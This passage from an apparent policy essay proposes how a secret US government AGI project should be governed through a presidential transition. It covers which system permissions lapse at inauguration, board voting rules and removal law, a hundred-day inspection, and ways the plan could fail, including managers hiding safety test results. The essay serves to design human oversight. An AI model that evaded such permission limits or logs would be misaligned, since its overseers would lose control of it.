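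The plan adds a party-balance rule taken from the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which has up to five members and no more than three from one party. A step that cannot be undone would need four votes, so one party's members could not approve it alone.

None of her seven safety features deals with a change of president, and she leaves the concentration of power outside the scope of her paper. She does want an emergency plan for a coup by people inside the project, and suggests that stopping one may take a shutdown or the armed forces. But the president commands the armed forces, so her design offers little protection if the president is behind the coup. The plan therefore also needs a ban on using the system to interfere with elections, the courts or the transfer of power.

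### Noon on 20 January

If every permission continues after noon on Inauguration Day, the new president may leave a dangerous one in force without having decided to, as could easily have happened to Kennedy with Eisenhower's nuclear instructions. If every permission lapses, the project's defenses switch off on a Saturday, while the country's leaders are together at the Capitol. The plan therefore separates defensive and routine work from everything else.

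| What the system may do | At noon |
|---|---|
| Defend the project's own networks | Continues for 30 days |
| Analyze intelligence that people then check | Continues for 30 days |
| Carry out cyber operations abroad | Lapses |
| Strike back at an attacker without a fresh order | Lapses |
| Start training runs or change its own instructions without approval | Lapses |

Staff build the expiry times into the system's accounts and access keys, so that permissions end even if everyone forgets about them. They test this on a separate copy in December, since a mistake could lock out the people in charge. The president-elect reviews the list in her last briefing and can sign any renewals right after taking the oath. The expiry protects her from permissions she doesn't know about, but it doesn't stop a president from knowingly renewing a permission because she wants what it allows.

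The outgoing president and his appointees lose their accounts at noon, and the board's staff check the next day that the accounts no longer work. The new president, vice president and national security advisor get access immediately, and cabinet secretaries get it when they take office.

The director, the head of security and the head of safety testing stay until 30 April. Without them, nobody in the new president's administration would know how to run the system. But they will also tend to defend what they built, as did the staff who wrote the nuclear war plan and then its replacement, which is a good reason to keep their stay short.

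Congress can ask officials to serve a fixed term, but it may not be able to stop a president from firing them. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president may remove members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can probably now fire the members of dozens of similar bodies at will too. In a separate case the same day, the Court upheld removal protection for Federal Reserve governors because of the Fed's "distinct historical tradition", which a new AGI board could not claim.

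The ruling left open whether a president can directly remove "inferior officers", who have limited authority and work under a more senior official. The head of safety testing might be one, so a fixed term could still protect that post. The board's members are much more exposed to removal. The Court declined to define executive power fully, but a board that can forbid the government to train a model would probably exercise it.

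Voting rules may hold up better. The Congressional Research Service lists quorums, supermajority votes and Senate confirmation among the tools Congress still has. Suppose the law requires four votes from the five-member board to approve a larger training run. If a president dismisses two members, the board can't approve the run until the Senate confirms a replacement, so the firings delay it. But a hostile Senate could block the project by refusing to confirm anyone.

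### The first hundred days

The permissions that continued after noon on 20 January expire on 19 February unless the president renews them. By then, she and people who answer to her will have had a month to watch the system at work.

An inspection runs from 1 February to 15 March. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a special inspector general with technical expertise, like the one Congress created for the reconstruction of Afghanistan. The inspectors compare the signed list with what they find, count the chips, check the computing logs against the permitted uses, and question junior staff without their managers present. Outside testers repeat a sample of the safety tests on an exact copy of the model. METR says measuring one model's time horizon typically takes at least one to two weeks, so six weeks is enough for a sample but not for every test on the list.

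On 2 April the president receives one paper setting out four choices: continue, return to an older version of the model, divide the work among several companies, or stop. In the paper, the managers make their case and a critic replies, as the Pentagon and Nixon's budget director did over the Manned Orbiting Laboratory. Each choice includes a plan for the staff, the contracts and the model weights, so that the president isn't in the position of Kennedy, who had no such plan for the Cuban exiles when he was deciding whether to cancel the Bay of Pigs invasion.

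The president decides by 16 April. On 30 April she reports to the leaders of the responsible congressional committees on what she kept or changed, what the inspectors found, and whom she dismissed and why. Her administration may still be waiting for the Senate to confirm its officials after a hundred days, so she can make a provisional decision and set a later date for the final one. Having a fixed date matters more than making the decision final. Kennedy did not hear a full briefing on the inherited nuclear war plan until day 236, and in the main case the AGI system's measured ability would already have grown 2.5 times between the election and the new president's hundredth day.

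### Four failures

Suppose two states are still counting votes in mid-November and neither candidate has conceded. The law gives both teams offices and money, but the plan keeps the project secret from both because the losing team may believe the winner stole the election. The briefings start when a candidate concedes or when the electors vote on 19 December, 32 days before the inauguration. If the dispute lasts until Congress counts the electoral votes on 6 January, the winner has only two weeks, and the managers can do little more than go through the single page and the permissions.

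The greater danger in a disputed election is that the sitting president uses the system to help one side, so the board's staff check the logs every week for breaches of the ban on election use. The permissions that lapse at noon will lapse no matter who takes the oath.

A president-elect might refuse the briefings, or accept them and ignore them, as Nixon did with the CIA's envelopes in 1968. The vice president-elect and the two cleared aides then attend in her place. If she distrusts the managers because the outgoing president chose them, she may still listen to the outside team, since she can pick one of its members. If she listens to nobody, the most dangerous permissions end at noon anyway, and she has 30 days to learn about the others. The plan handles this failure better than any other, although she may lose a permission she would have wanted to keep.

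If the new president dies in March, the vice president has already heard both briefings and doesn't have to wait thirteen days to be briefed, as Truman did. Permissions stay in force when a president dies, because the successor may need the system during the emergency, but the new president must renew them within ten days. The sitting vice president also needs a full briefing, in case the outgoing president dies in December. The hardest case is a vacant vice presidency, like the one after Kennedy's assassination, when the speaker of the House is next in line. The White House keeps a sealed copy of the single page for the speaker, who opens it only on taking over.

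The hardest failure to catch is a manager hiding a bad test result, as the A-12's contractors hid their delays and rising costs. But every test of a model uses computing time, so inspectors can check the logs for runs that match no result on the list. Hastings-Woodhouse also proposes a dissent channel that lets someone else argue an employee's case, so that the employee stays anonymous.

For urgent warnings, she suggests copying CRITIC, a government system that alerts the president and other senior officials at the same time. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. During the transition, the president-elect's cleared aides would also receive these alerts, so that no manager could withhold them from her.

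These measures would catch a deleted report more reliably than a misleading one. METR found that much of the evidence Anthropic later redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were very uncertain about it. When evidence is this ambiguous, a manager can honestly choose the reassuring interpretation. The inspectors would notice only if they saw the raw results, and even then they might not agree.

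### Leaks, delay and the veto

Under the plan, about 25 more people would learn about the project: the winner and running mate, two aides, three outside experts, five board members, eight legislators and a handful of inspectors. That is about 4 percent more than the 600 who already have access. The percentage understates the risk, since politicians and their aides have more reason to talk to reporters than engineers do. But the newcomers would get no weights or technical designs, so they could reveal that the project exists and roughly what it can do, not how to build it. Those details could still leak from people who work on the project, as the secrets of the atomic bomb did to Soviet spies.

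Consultation also takes time that a rival could use. Even if all progress stopped during the seven days' notice, the project would forgo about 4 percent of growth in the main case and 18 percent with a 30-day doubling time. A full freeze from election to inauguration would forgo much more, a factor of 1.5 in the main case and 5.5 with the 30-day doubling time. If a rival is about to take a dangerous lead, the president can skip the notice and the vote, but must tell the congressional leaders the same day. A president who wanted to abuse the system would also claim such an emergency. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the people who assess foreign progress kept apart from those who build AGI, because the builders could exaggerate a threat to justify going faster. This separation would also make it harder for a president to invent an emergency.

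The most serious objection is that the veto would let five unelected people stop a president from using a system the president believes the country needs. Hastings-Woodhouse would limit the board to judging technical safety and leave strategy to others, but she concedes there is no clear line between the two. Fear of losing to a rival can change how much risk a board member will accept.

The plan addresses this by giving the board different powers before and after the inauguration. Between the election and the inauguration, the board's refusal is binding except in an emergency, because the outgoing president will not have to live with the result and the voters have already chosen someone else. Once inaugurated, the new president can overrule the board in writing, but must first wait 14 days and tell the congressional leaders why. This weakens the voting rule, since a president could wait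 out the 14 days instead of finding four votes. It also lets a reckless president get her way unless Congress acts within those 14 days.
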